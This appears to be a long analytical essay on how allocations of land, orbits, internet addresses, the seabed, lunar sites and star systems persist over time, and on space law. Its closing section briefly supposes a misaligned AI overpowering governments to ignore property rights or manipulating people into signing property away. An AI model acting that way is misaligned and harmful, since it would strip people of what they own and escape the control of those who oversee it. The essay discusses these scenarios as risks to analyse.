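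Like the Georgia lotteries, these cases suggest that changing an allocation rule may affect who is rich a century later less than one would expect. But education and connections helped these families recover largely by leading to good jobs or businesses, and few families could recover this way if labour earned almost nothing.

### Land reform

Governments can break up large holdings and transfer the land to new owners, as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan did after the Second World War. Japan's government bought land from landlords at fixed prices, which inflation soon made trivial, and sold it to the tenants. The share of Japanese farmland worked by tenants fell from almost half to about a tenth within a few years. Taiwan's government paid landlords partly in shares of state companies, so some of them became industrialists. Landlords in all three countries never got their estates back.

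Land reform in Japan, Taiwan and South Korea took place under unusual circumstances. An American army occupied Japan. Taiwan's rulers had just arrived from the mainland and had no obligations to local landlords. In South Korea, Japanese owners had left, and the government had to compete with Communist North Korea, which had already redistributed land. Without such conditions, large landowners have often blocked or weakened reform.

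The political scientist Michael Albertus argues in *Land Power* (2025) that redistributing land shapes a society for generations, just as the earlier division did. He compares reforms that gave land to settlers, tenants, cooperatives and collective farms. In his account, the East Asian reforms helped make those countries more equal and prosperous, while land grants to settlers in North America enriched white families and left Indigenous people poor. Mexico gave land to rural communities, but for most of the twentieth century their members could not sell it or borrow against it, which made them dependent on the ruling party.

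Land reform's contribution to East Asia's growth is hard to measure because these countries also invested in schools, promoted exports and received American aid. Its effects on landholding are clearer. In Peru, 20% of household heads just outside the mita zone had received land through the reform, compared with 9% of those inside. By 1994, land was somewhat more equally divided in places where haciendas had been most common, because there had been more land to redistribute.

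Japan's reform also had lasting drawbacks. Laws designed to stop landlords from returning made it hard for farmers to combine their plots, and the average farm stayed at around one hectare for decades. When a government redistributes a resource, it creates a new initial allocation, which may be no easier to correct than the one it replaced.

### Death, conquest and revolution

Even the 584 years covered by the Florentine records are short compared with the timescales MacAskill considers. If family advantages kept fading at the past rate, with each generation retaining 85% of the previous generation's advantage, about 0.002% of the original advantage would remain after 2,000 years, which is effectively none.

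But how fast family advantages fade depends on how often property passes to a new generation. If owners lived for 3,000 years instead of passing on their property after about 30, and advantages faded only at inheritance, the fading that took 600 years in Florence would take 60,000. People also lose fortunes during their own lives, so the real figure would be lower.

The largest breaks in the persistence of land and family wealth came from force. The American Civil War ended slaveholders' claims to own people, a revolution dispossessed China's elite, a military government dissolved Peru's haciendas, and a foreign occupation made Japan's land reform possible. Each time, somebody had enough power to overrule the existing owners. If one group held most of the world's resources and the means to defend them, there might be nobody strong enough to overrule it.

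## Case histories of dividing new resources, and space law today

Satellite orbits, internet addresses and the deep seabed are closer precedents for space than the farmland of India and Peru, which had occupants long before officials divided it. Hardly anyone wanted these newer resources until technology made them useful. These cases can show how an allocation rule works and how it fails but, like the persistence studies, they can't show how often such rules fail.

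### First come, first served

A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator circles the Earth once a day, so it stays over the same spot and a dish on the ground can point at it without moving. Satellites too close together in this geostationary orbit interfere with each other's signals. American regulators adopted a spacing of two degrees in 1983, which leaves room for 180 satellites that use the same frequencies.

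Governments apply for orbital positions on behalf of their satellite operators through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio use. The basic rule is first come, first served, and later applicants must avoid interfering with earlier ones. A claim lapses if no satellite is in place within seven years, but an operator that keeps replacing its old satellites can hold a good position indefinitely. The countries that could launch first gained most, but Tonga also did well. In the late 1980s it applied for 16 positions, far more than it needed, then settled for six after other members objected and leased them to foreign companies.

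In 1976 eight equatorial countries claimed the stretches of geostationary orbit above them. No space power accepted this, but Colombia declared in March 2024 that its segment of the orbit is part of Colombia, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon and other celestial bodies*. France objected to Colombia's interpretation in January 2025, according to the UK Government.

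Most poorer countries wanted only a guarantee that there would be room for them later. In 1988 ITU members agreed to reserve at least one position, with a set of frequencies, for every member state. They mostly chose frequencies that were still lightly used, which avoided displacing working satellites. Many of the reserved positions have never had a satellite, since they are of little use to a country that can't afford one.

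Administrators first allocated internet addresses under an even looser rule. The original system, IPv4, has 2³² addresses, or about 4.3 billion. In the 1980s and early 1990s, administrators gave them out free to organisations that asked, sometimes in blocks of 16.8 million. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Ford Motor Company each got a block of that size, 1/256 of the world's supply.

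The central pool of addresses ran out in February 2011. By then, regional registries had begun to allow sales. That year Microsoft paid a bankrupt company $7.5 million for 666,624 addresses, about $11 each. Prices later rose above $50, then fell. At $30 each, one of the large early blocks would be worth about $500 million. Trade moved addresses to people who would use them. MIT, for example, sold about half of its block to Amazon in 2017. But buyers in countries that came online late had to pay for addresses, while early American institutions had received theirs for free.

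Stanford University gave its block of addresses back in 2000, but few others did. Engineers made the early division matter less by letting many devices share one address and by designing a new system, IPv6, with 2¹²⁸ addresses. IPv6 took decades to spread, but it made addresses plentiful. Nobody can create a second geostationary orbit, although undersea cables and satellites in lower orbits now carry some of the traffic that once required it.

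### Dividing the sea

Until the middle of the twentieth century, most countries controlled only the first few miles of sea off their coasts. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which states agreed in 1982, each coastal state has exclusive rights to the fish, oil and minerals in a zone extending 200 nautical miles from its shore. Inhabited islands get the same zone. Kiribati has about 800 square kilometres of land and more than three million square kilometres of sea. France has one of the two largest zones in the world, nearly all of it around overseas territories left from its empire. More than 40 landlocked countries got no zone. Because the rule gave rights to whoever already owned the coastline, the existing division of land largely determined how the sea was divided.

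These zones have lasted well. Even the United States, which never joined the convention, declared its own 200-mile zone in 1983. Each coastal state has a reason to patrol its own waters and to respect a rule that helps it keep others out.

Under the convention, the seabed further out is the common heritage of mankind, and the International Seabed Authority licenses mining there. A company that wants to mine metal-rich nodules must normally propose an area big enough for two mines of equal estimated value. The authority then chooses one half to reserve for poorer countries or for its own mining enterprise. The company has an incentive to divide the area fairly because it doesn't know which half it will keep.

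Industrial countries disliked much of the original scheme, especially its limits on production and compulsory transfers of technology. In 1994 the members removed both, and many industrial countries joined, though the United States did not. The reserved areas haven't worked quite as intended, since a Canadian company gained access to some of them through subsidiaries that Nauru and Tonga sponsored. In April 2025, when the authority still had no final rules for commercial mining, the company's American subsidiary applied to the US government for permission to mine the international seabed.

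A common regime is clearly weak if a powerful country can license companies outside it. But the long delay also had an advantage, because no commercial deep-sea mining had begun and so nobody had built up holdings that would be hard to take back. The difficulty and expense of such mining probably did at least as much as the law to keep it from starting.

### Shares for everyone

Between October 1992 and the middle of 1994, Russia's government gave its citizens about 148 million vouchers, one each, to exchange for shares in state companies. People could sell their vouchers immediately, and many did, for between roughly $4 and $20. Even at $20 each, the vouchers together were worth only about $3 billion. Inflation had destroyed most people's savings, and few could tell what a share in a Soviet factory might be worth.

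In Russia's voucher privatisation, managers and workers could buy shares on favourable terms, and they ended up with about two-thirds of the typical privatised company. Managers and outside investors then bought shares from the workers. By 2003, some two dozen business groups controlled about two-fifths of the sales in a large World Bank survey of Russian industry. Ownership also became concentrated because the government handed some of the best oil and metals companies to a few bankers in 1995 and 1996, in auctions that the bankers organised.

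The United States restricted sales when it divided Native American reservations. Under a law passed in 1887, officials split shared tribal land into family plots, typically of up to 160 acres, and opened much of the rest to settlers. The government was supposed to hold each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the family could not freely sell it, and then issue a full title. Many families who received full titles soon sold their land or lost it over unpaid taxes. Native landholdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended the policy and kept the remaining plots in trust indefinitely.

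Plots with and without full titles therefore still lie side by side. Dippel, Frye and Leonard compared them using satellite images and found that the trust plots were still less developed and less farmed many decades after the original division. Officials tended to give full titles to owners they considered competent, so part of the gap could come from differences between the first owners or their land. Comparing neighbouring plots reduces this problem but may not remove it.

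Inheritance made matters worse, because trust land usually passed to all of an owner's heirs jointly. If each owner has four heirs, a plot that starts with one owner has 256 after four generations. One 40-acre tract that the US Supreme Court described in 1987 had 439 owners, a third of whom received less than five cents a year in rent. The tract was worth $8,000 and cost the government about $17,560 a year to administer.

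Russia's shares were easy to sell and soon ended up with a few owners, while the trust restrictions kept land in Native hands but made it hard to use. This trade-off may be less severe for other resources. Much of the difficulty on reservations came from splitting control of a field among hundreds of people. A right to a share of income would avoid that problem because it requires no joint decisions.

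### Terms that expire

In 1964 the United States and its partners founded Intelsat under interim agreements, and it built the first global network of communications satellites. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later, and the agreements came into force four years after that, according to Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025).

The American company Comsat originally held 61% of Intelsat's shares and votes, and managed the whole system. Under the permanent agreements, a country's share depended on how much it used the network, no member could cast more than 40% of the votes, and management gradually passed to Intelsat's own staff. The American share continued to fall as other countries' traffic grew.

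Forethought thinks the temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join, but an expiry date alone would probably not have made the United States give up control. The temporary terms stayed in force until members agreed on new ones, so the United States, which benefited from them, could have dragged out the talks. But it had a reason to reach an agreement, because a global telephone network is of little use unless other countries build ground stations and make calls. A country that needed nothing from the others might have let the talks fail.

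### Who may own what in space

The basis of space law is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all the major space powers have joined. Under Article I, every state is free to explore and use space. Under Article II, space and celestial bodies are "not subject to national appropriation", whether by a claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. Martinez and Johnson (2026), in *Is space a Global Common?*, interpret this as making annexation legally impossible. A country can build a base on the Moon, but it cannot make the ground its territory.

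Forethought points out that the treaty's phrase "the Moon and other celestial bodies" makes everything except the Moon sound like an afterthought, though the rest of the solar system has far more resources. That phrase would also have to cover any claim to another star.

Some American libertarians argue that Article II applies only to nations, so a company or private person could own part of the Moon. This argument seems weak, because a state would have to enforce any private title to lunar land, and in doing so it would be doing much of what Article II rules out. Article VI also requires states to authorise and supervise what their companies do in space.

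It is less clear whether a company may own what it digs up. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, argues that extraction implies ownership, and that the treaty explicitly rules out appropriation "by means of use". The usual reply is that a crew owns the fish it catches on the high seas, even though nobody owns the high seas. States have also treated lunar samples as property, and some Soviet ones sold at auction in New York in 1993. But these were tiny amounts. If a crater holds a limited amount of ice and one company removes all of it, there is none left for anyone who arrives later, even though nobody owns the crater.

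Members of the Moon Agreement of 1979 accept that the Moon and its resources are the common heritage of mankind, and agree to create an international regime to govern mining when it is about to become feasible. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* (2025), a think-tank report in favour of common ownership, credits the L5 Society, a group of space enthusiasts and entrepreneurs, with stopping American ratification in 1980. The other leading space powers also stayed out. Saudi Arabia withdrew in 2024, which Martinez and Johnson say brought the number of parties back down to 17. The members have never created the regime.

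The United States has instead written its own view into national law. Under a 2015 statute, an American who recovers a resource from space may "possess, own, transport, use, and sell" it, subject to the country's international obligations. Congress added that the United States was not claiming sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar laws.

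In 2020 the United States and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles for civil activity in space. The signatories affirm that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation. They also accept "safety zones" around an operation, where other countries should avoid disturbing it. Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory in October 2026 (Shaw 2026, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*).

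A shared interpretation by 77 governments carries some legal weight, because international lawyers interpret a treaty partly by how its parties apply it. But China and Russia are also parties to the Outer Space Treaty, and they have not signed the accords. They are planning their own lunar research station, and a 2011 American law prevents NASA from working with China's government without special permission. The two groups still overlap. Serbia was already a member of the Chinese-led project when it signed the accords, according to *Serbia and Mauritius joined the Artemis Agreements*, from Ukraine's Space Center.

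The UN committee on outer space, which includes both groups, has a working group on space resources. Open Lunar Foundation's *UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee 2025 Updates* (2025) reports modest progress and broad agreement on general points, such as non-appropriation and peaceful use. In 2026 the working group asked its chairs to prepare a consolidated draft of recommended principles by early September. It also scheduled up to six more meetings, starting later that month, aiming for consensus by 2027 (United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* (2026)). These principles would not be binding, and because the committee works by consensus, a single country can block a text.

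### A million satellites

On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates commercial radio use in the United States, approved SpaceX's plan to launch one million satellites that would serve as data centres. Many companies want to put data centres in the same kind of orbit, a "dawn-dusk" orbit, which follows the line between day and night and so keeps a satellite in sunlight almost all the time. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* estimates that solar panels there produce three to five times as much energy as at a good site on the ground.

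In May 2026, when there were just over 15,000 active satellites of all kinds, Shi and Christensen (2026), in *To ODC or not to ODC*, listed the known plans for orbital data centres. These were the largest:

| Company | Country | Planned satellites |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | United States | 1,000,000 |
| Starcloud | United States | 88,000 |
| Blue Origin | United States | 51,600 |
| Cowboy Space | United States | 20,000 |
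| ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab | China | 2,800 |

American companies account for more than 99% of all the satellites on the list.

The FCC's approval gives SpaceX permission to operate but no ownership of an orbit. The approval requires SpaceX to launch one satellite by November 2033, 10% of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040 (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*). ITU members adopted the same intervals for large constellations in 2019 to discourage companies from reserving frequencies they would never use. Even so, a single satellite is enough to meet the deadlines until 2035.

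SpaceX also asked the FCC to waive its usual "processing round", according to an FCC notice (2026). In a processing round, the FCC considers competing applications together, so the company that files first has less of an advantage.

Shi and Christensen point out that nobody in this system is responsible for dividing up the physical room in the best orbits. The FCC and the ITU mainly prevent radio interference, and these satellites would communicate largely by laser, which the usual coordination does not fully cover. The first company to fill those orbits may get something close to possession, because later operators have to steer around its satellites.

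Rules written for individual satellites also don't suit constellations of this size. If each of a million satellites had a 1-in-1,000 chance of a collision, there would be about a thousand collisions. If SpaceX disposed of 99% of them, 10,000 dead satellites would remain. The FCC said effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction.

SpaceX is unlikely to launch anything like a million satellites. An analyst quoted by S&P Global warns of a large gap between what companies request from the FCC and what they launch. In the documents for its stock market listing, SpaceX itself described orbital data centres as technically complex and commercially unproven. Satellites in low orbits also last only a few years. As with chips, a company would have to keep spending to hold its place, which makes this a weaker form of lock-in than owning land. But operators have kept geostationary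 positions for decades by replacing their satellites, and a company that earned enough from its satellites to replace them could do the same.

### The best places on the Moon

Land on the Moon is plentiful, except for a few valuable places near its poles. Some craters there never receive sunlight and contain ice, which could supply drinking water and rocket fuel. *One Small Step* (Cutie, Aravindan and Norlen, 2023) cites an estimate that lunar ice could be worth $10 million per cubic metre, because carrying water from Earth is so expensive. A few nearby ridges are in sunlight almost all the time, so a base there would have nearly continuous solar power. The United States and China both plan to build near the south pole.

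States register the objects they launch into space, but Cutie and colleagues note that there is no equivalent process for operations on the surface. A mining company can't record which site it intends to use, and no body has the authority to settle the dispute if another company wants the same site. Cutie and colleagues propose that states register the location, timing and purpose of each operation in advance and agree on a procedure for arbitration. Registration would make conflict less likely, though it could start a rush to file if it gave priority to whoever filed first. Tonga's applications for orbital positions suggest that some countries would register sites they had no plans to use.

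A country could take control of a small site without claiming to own it. In 2016 Elvis, Milligan and Krolikowski imagined a country placing a solar telescope on one of the brightest ridges. Because visitors would disturb the telescope, the country could ask everyone to stay away, which would give it control of the ridge without breaking Article II. They estimated that the brightest ridges cover about one square kilometre in total. A safety zone with a radius of one kilometre would cover more than three times that area.

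Under the Artemis Accords, a safety zone should end when the operation does, and its size should depend on what the operation involves. The size limit would prevent a country from declaring a zone far larger than its operation needs, but a base with no planned closing date could keep its zone indefinitely.

### Property or commons

The White House's Council of Economic Advisers made a detailed case for private rights in *Exploring New Frontiers in Space Policy and Property Rights* (2021). One of its examples is the early American oil industry. Oil belonged to whoever pumped it out of the ground, so companies with wells above the same reservoir raced to empty it. This released the pressure that pushed the oil upwards, leaving much of the oil underground. In 1914 the head of the federal mining bureau estimated that the industry was wasting a quarter of the value of its production. The council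 fears a similar race for resources in space.

Under current American law, set by the 2015 statute, people own a resource only once they have obtained it, as they did under the old oil rule. The council says that avoiding a race would require clear rights to resources still in the ground, but Article II makes these very difficult to grant. The United States may therefore have chosen the kind of private right most likely to cause a wasteful rush.

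The council also cites broader evidence that people invest more when their rights are secure. In Argentina, for instance, households that received titles to their homes improved their walls and roofs by around 40% more than households without titles. The council predicted that clearer rights and other policies would help raise annual private investment in space from $18 billion in 2019 to $46 billion by 2028. It was defending the policies of the president it worked for, but the link between secure rights and investment is well established. That evidence covers investment over years or decades, though, so it is little help in predicting who would own the results in a thousand years.

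David Friedman, in *Property Rights in Space*, is more selective. He thinks property is worth having when a thing is scarce, when people need a reason to produce or maintain it, and when owners can easily detect trespassers. Empty space isn't scarce, and asteroids are plentiful enough that we are unlikely to run out for centuries. Geostationary positions are scarce, and an owner who could sell one would have a reason to clear away a dead satellite.

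Supporters of a commons care more about who benefits. Common Wealth argues that private ownership would transfer resources from humanity to a few rich companies, and so increase inequality on Earth. It also objects that the companies have helped to write the rules. Representatives of space companies were among the decision-making members of an influential group that met in The Hague and proposed allowing companies to own what they mine. A commons could in principle share the proceeds with countries that have no space programme, and with people not yet born.

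Martinez and Johnson reply that space is not legally a commons. The Outer Space Treaty gives states the freedom to use space without making humanity its owner. They think it would be arrogant for humanity to claim collective ownership of other planets, and would rather states agree on what counts as responsible behaviour.

Their legal point seems right, but it implies that the present situation is less equal than the word "commons" suggests. If humanity owned the Moon jointly, countries without rockets could demand a share of what others took from it. But if nobody owns it and everyone is free to use it, they have no such claim, and most of the benefits go to whoever can get there. Martinez and Johnson cite a study of space agreements that found richer countries were less likely to use the language of the commons.

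## Calculations about claims to star systems

Ice on the Moon and good orbits around Earth are worth little compared with the Sun's energy, and the Sun is only one star. According to *A Map of the Universe*, a radio signal sent today would eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars. Nobody has captured more than a tiny fraction of the Sun's output or landed a machine in another star system, so arguments about who could claim these resources rest on calculation. Researchers use known physics to work out what hypothetical technology could do.

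Within the solar system, the worry is that one group could turn a short lead into power over everyone else. Nearly all resources are in other star systems, where the question is whether the first owners could keep them.

### A head start around the Sun

The Sun emits about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives Earth's share as two-billionths, but Earth's size and distance from the Sun imply about half a billionth.) A Dyson swarm, a cloud of mirrors and solar collectors in separate orbits around the Sun, could collect more of this energy. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated how quickly robots could build one out of the planet Mercury.

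"Eternity in Six Hours" describes dismantling Mercury to build solar collectors, starting with a square kilometre of solar panels on its surface. A tenth of the power is used to launch rock into space, where factories take five years to turn half of it into new collectors, which beam back power for more mining. The planet is gone in 31 years, with most of it removed in the last four. These figures imply that capacity roughly triples each year. If two groups mined Mercury this way and one began two years earlier, it would end up with about nine-tenths of the planet. Five years seems slow for advanced factories, and with faster ones a lead of months might be enough to secure a similar share.

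Whether anyone gets this chance depends on what happens on Earth. One group could take lasting control at any of three stages: on Earth through AI or economic growth, around the Sun with a Dyson swarm, or among the stars by settling them first. A group that took control at an earlier stage could shut everyone else out of the later ones.

Growth on Earth alone may be enough to determine who can claim star systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a level of fusion power at which waste heat alone would warm the planet by around 25°C. By the standard formula for a planet's temperature, that would take nearly 3,000 times current human energy use, or between eleven and twelve doublings. At one doubling a month, the rate in Davidson's scenario of a dominant company, this would take about a year. A group that pulled far enough ahead in that time could decide who was allowed to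 launch anything into space.

A country that was behind on Earth could overtake the leader by moving into space first. It would then have an advantage because latecomers would still have to lift their equipment out of Earth's gravity. But a leading power that understood the stakes would be unlikely to wait two years before starting its own swarm, and it could try to stop a weaker rival from building one. A large gap seems most likely to open if the leader doesn't notice what its rival is building, or doesn't take it seriously.

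Someone who controlled most of the Sun's energy could probably stop others from leaving for the stars. So a rule for dividing star systems would matter mainly if several groups were still strong enough to insist on it.

### Six hours of sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to know why we see no aliens, and whether aliens could have reached us from other galaxies. To study this, they asked whether humans could settle every galaxy within reach by sending machines that build copies of themselves from local materials on arrival.

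They assume the self-copying machine weighs 30 grams. An acorn weighs about a gram and can grow into an oak tree that makes more acorns, and a few grams of material that stores information as densely as DNA could hold the necessary software and blueprints. They also use a more cautious figure of 500 tonnes, from a detailed design published in 1980.

The machine must slow down when it arrives, so it has to carry a rocket and fuel. If it weighs m₁ and travels at speed v, the probe's mass at launch is

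m₀ = m₁ × exp[artanh(v/c)/u],

where c is the speed of light and u measures the engine's performance. For a fission rocket u is about 0.04, so stopping from half the speed of light takes about a million times the machine's own mass. A 30-gram machine needs a probe of about 31 tonnes, which Armstrong and Sandberg round up to 35.

A launcher near the Sun supplies the initial speed. The energy for each probe is

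E = (γ − 1)m₀c², with γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

A 15-tonne probe travelling at 80% of the speed of light has 9 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy. Armstrong and Sandberg consider sending two such probes to each of 762 million galaxies, which would take 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second, and they assume a sixth of this reaches the probes after losses. The launch would therefore use about six hours of the Sun's output.

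| Braking rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Solar output needed, 30-gram machine | Solar output needed, 500-tonne machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a lower figure, less than a minute of sunlight for 10 billion probes, because it calculates a theoretical minimum for one-kilogram probes with no spares or losses. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, each machine that arrives builds its own Dyson swarm and launches probes at the other stars in its galaxy. Two or three generations of machines would be enough to reach almost every star.

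The result depends heavily on the machine's weight. A group that needed six hours of sunlight might finish before anyone could object, but one that needed 11,400 years would have to control the Sun for longer than any state has existed. The result also depends on full automation, which Armstrong and Sandberg assume because people have been good at automating tasks and copying nature.

They consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and dust the most vulnerable. At 99% of the speed of light, hitting a grain of about a billionth of a gram would destroy a probe. The number of probes needed for one to survive is exp(dAρ), where d is the distance, A the probe's cross-section and ρ the density of dangerous grains. For the furthest galaxies this comes to 31, which they round up to 40. With ten times as much dust, each of these galaxies would require 31¹⁰ probes, or nearly a million billion.

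Sandberg returned to the problem in *Space races* (2018). Some newer research indicates that space contains more large grains than he and Armstrong had assumed. Gas would also heat a fast probe and bombard it with radiation. But slower probes could go further than the first calculation allowed. The expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting probe. A probe launched at half the speed of light would go 86% further if it stopped every billion years to accelerate again, which would bring more than six times as many galaxies within reach.

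### Overtaking on the way

Sandberg also asked what would happen if two groups raced each other. If they start together with the same technology and can see each other's plans, the richer group wins everything by sending a probe to each of its rival's targets and using its extra energy to make its probes faster. A group with 51% of the Sun's energy could in principle take all the galaxies. Early holdings have a much stronger effect here than in any of the land and lottery studies, where early advantages mostly shrank.

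The richer group's advantage weakens if dust or heat sets a top speed that both groups can reach. Launching more probes then only improves a group's chance of arriving first, so the poorer group would win some of the time. The richer group could also lose by launching too early. In one of Sandberg's examples, it sends probes straight to a destination 200 light-years away, and they arrive after 240 years. Its poorer rival first gathers energy from nearby stars, launches faster probes and gets there after 214 years.

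Leaving first is worth surprisingly little over long distances. A probe with speed v₂ can leave later than a slower one with speed v₁ and still arrive first, provided the delay is less than

L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂),

where L is the distance. Compare probes travelling at 80% and 81% of the speed of light. To reach a star 10 light-years away first, the faster one must leave within 56 days of the slower one. To reach a galaxy a billion light-years away first, it could leave 15 million years later (ignoring the expansion of the universe). First possession would therefore reward a short head start among the nearest stars, but distant galaxies would go to whoever eventually had the fastest probes.

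### Taking a settled system

Reaching a star system first gains little if someone else can take it afterwards. Castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers learned to overcome them. *Persistent Path-Dependence* suggests that defence dominance, where holding territory requires far fewer resources than seizing it, could last in a civilisation that has already invented everything it ever will. The first owners of the stars could then keep them, even if they had received them under a misguided plan.

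This argument depends on defence having the advantage over attack between star systems, and the evidence for that is thin. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says in a footnote that its authors know of no canonical discussion of the question. They expect defence to have the advantage because attacking across such distances would take a lot of resources and bring little benefit, and because defenders could surround their system with dust.

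Defenders would probably have enough material for the dust. Placing ten grains, each large enough to destroy a small probe, in front of every square centimetre of a shell as wide as Neptune's orbit would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ kilograms, or 4% of the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid. Keeping the dust in place might be harder, and a heavily shielded projectile could still get through.

Sandberg adds that defenders could destroy their resources if they were about to lose them. An invader who only wanted those resources would then have spent its own on the journey and gained nothing. This threat wouldn't deter an attacker who wanted the defenders gone.

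An attacker who only wants to destroy has several advantages. A laser beam arrives without warning, and planets follow predictable orbits. A 10-tonne projectile at 99% of the speed of light carries as much energy as a million one-megaton bombs. Even if defenders 10 light-years away saw the launch, they would then have only 37 days before impact, or 13 months if the projectile travelled at 90% of the speed of light.

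Beren Millidge's essay *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* proposes that defenders use lasers to push projectiles off course and spread out among billions of small habitats on random orbits, so that an attacker has no target worth hitting. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an unsigned physics review of the essay, accepts that its conclusion may be right but says several steps in its argument are wrong. For example, Millidge suggests sheltering habitats behind a giant black hole, but the review points out that the black hole's gravity would focus light onto them.

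The laser defence also depends on early detection. A projectile moving at 90% of the speed of light takes about 4,000 seconds to cover the last light-hour, which is the engagement time the review gives. But light from the start of that stretch takes 3,600 seconds to reach the target, so defenders there have about 400 seconds to respond unless more distant sensors have already warned them.

New settlements would be much easier to take than old ones. Armstrong and Sandberg's machines need decades to build a Dyson swarm, but a rival's probe might arrive 56 days after the first, so both sides could still be building when fighting began. In that case, arriving first would not settle who owned the system. Defence may also be weaker than attack near Earth. *Space governance*, a profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that satellites are vulnerable and hard to repair, and that the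 openness of space might favour attackers.

Capturing a mature system intact looks very hard, but destroying much of it may not be. The owners could therefore keep their system and still have to pay off anyone who threatened it, so a secure title would not guarantee control of what the system produced. The owners might also lose control of the machines inside the system, which defences against outsiders would not prevent.

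### Burning the prize

A race for first possession can waste much of the prize's value. In economist Gordon Tullock's model of a contest, each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Two equal rivals together spend half the prize's value, and ten together spend 90% of it.

Hanson (1998) argued in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* that something similar could happen on a frontier in space. He assumed that nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed systems, so each goes to whoever arrives first. Settlers differ in how much they care about speed, and those who quickly turn what they find into new probes move ahead of those who stay to build something lasting. After enough generations, the leading settlers all put speed first. At the front, on average only one of the probes launched from each system survives to settle another. Hanson compared this to a wildfire that burns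 the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

If Hanson is right, the first division of resources on Earth might have little effect on who ends up with the stars. Selection would favour settlers who cared most about speed, however small their original share.

Armstrong and Sandberg reply that selection needs many generations. Hanson's settlers travel in short hops, but Armstrong and Sandberg's probes go directly to distant galaxies, so there are perhaps two steps between the original society and its furthest colony. Sandberg adds that going faster brings little further benefit near the top speed, so launching the probes would take little energy compared with what they could reach. Even a group that burned the whole solar system would use up only one star's resources, out of about 2 × 10²¹ stars.

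This is a good answer to the claim that a race would consume most of the cosmos, but only if the long direct flights are possible. If dust forced settlers to travel in short hops, Hanson's model would fit better. Sandberg also allows an exception for rivals who have reached the top speed and keep launching extra probes for more chances to win, which could use up any amount of resources. He warns that distant colonies could waste a great deal if they lost contact before anyone had agreed on rules.

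In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) also makes the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. A division of claims that everyone respected would remove the reason to race, even if the division wasn't very good.

### The price of waiting

If people wait to launch until they have settled the rules, more distant galaxies will move permanently out of reach, because the expansion of the universe is accelerating. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in long-exposure images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already so far away that we will never see them as they are today. No probe launched now could reach them either.

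The cost of delay follows from the size of the region that is still within reach. Sandberg puts its edge at 4.71 billion parsecs, which is about 15.4 billion light-years measured in today's distances. Anything that leaves a year later at the speed of light can reach one light-year less far. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the fraction lost each year is

3 × 1/(15.4 billion) ≈ 1/(5 billion).

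| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 in 5 billion |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 5 million |
| 1 million years | 1 in 5,000 |
| 100 million years | About 2% |

If 10 billion galaxies are within reach, we lose about two for each year we wait. Stars also burn fuel in that time, but a star like the Sun lasts around 10 billion years, so this adds only about another 1 part in 10 billion a year. Aliens would increase the loss, but it would still be small. If we would otherwise meet them a billion light-years away, and both sides expanded at nearly the speed of light, a year's delay would move the boundary half a light-year towards us, and we would lose about 1 part in 700 million of our region.

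Spending a thousand years developing a better rule would therefore be worthwhile if the rule improved the expected value of the future by more than about 1 part in 5 million. This is a strong reason not to hand out all the claims at once, and people would have time to release them in stages.

But the calculation counts the loss to humanity as a whole. A group that waits while its rivals launch could lose every galaxy it wanted, which gives it a reason to go early even if everyone would be better off waiting. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a dissident group might also launch a few probes to escape, which nobody could catch if they were fast enough. A dominant power might settle the universe first just to prevent this.

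The Outer Space Treaty bans national claims to celestial bodies, but it doesn't stop anyone from sending a probe. 80,000 Hours thinks governments might find it easier to agree about distant stars than about asteroid mining, because they care less about gains so far in the future, though it says this may not hold in practice. The best time to agree would be before anyone can launch, since nobody could recall a probe after launch unless it was built to obey recall orders.

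## Whether property rights would survive advanced AI

Human governments backed the claims to Georgia's farms, Florence's fortunes and Tonga's orbital positions. A share in an AI company can become a claim to a galaxy only if someone still enforces property rights once AI is far more capable than people. Some writers on AI risk think such enforcement is very unlikely.

A misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, could ignore people's property rights if it were stronger than every government. It might also acquire property legally by persuading people to sign it away. Property rights might not survive even if developers succeed in giving an AI the goals they intended. A chief executive with a superintelligent AI that obeyed only him would be unlikely to step down just because the board had a legal right to dismiss him. An AI that cared about everyone might have no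 reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it was built.

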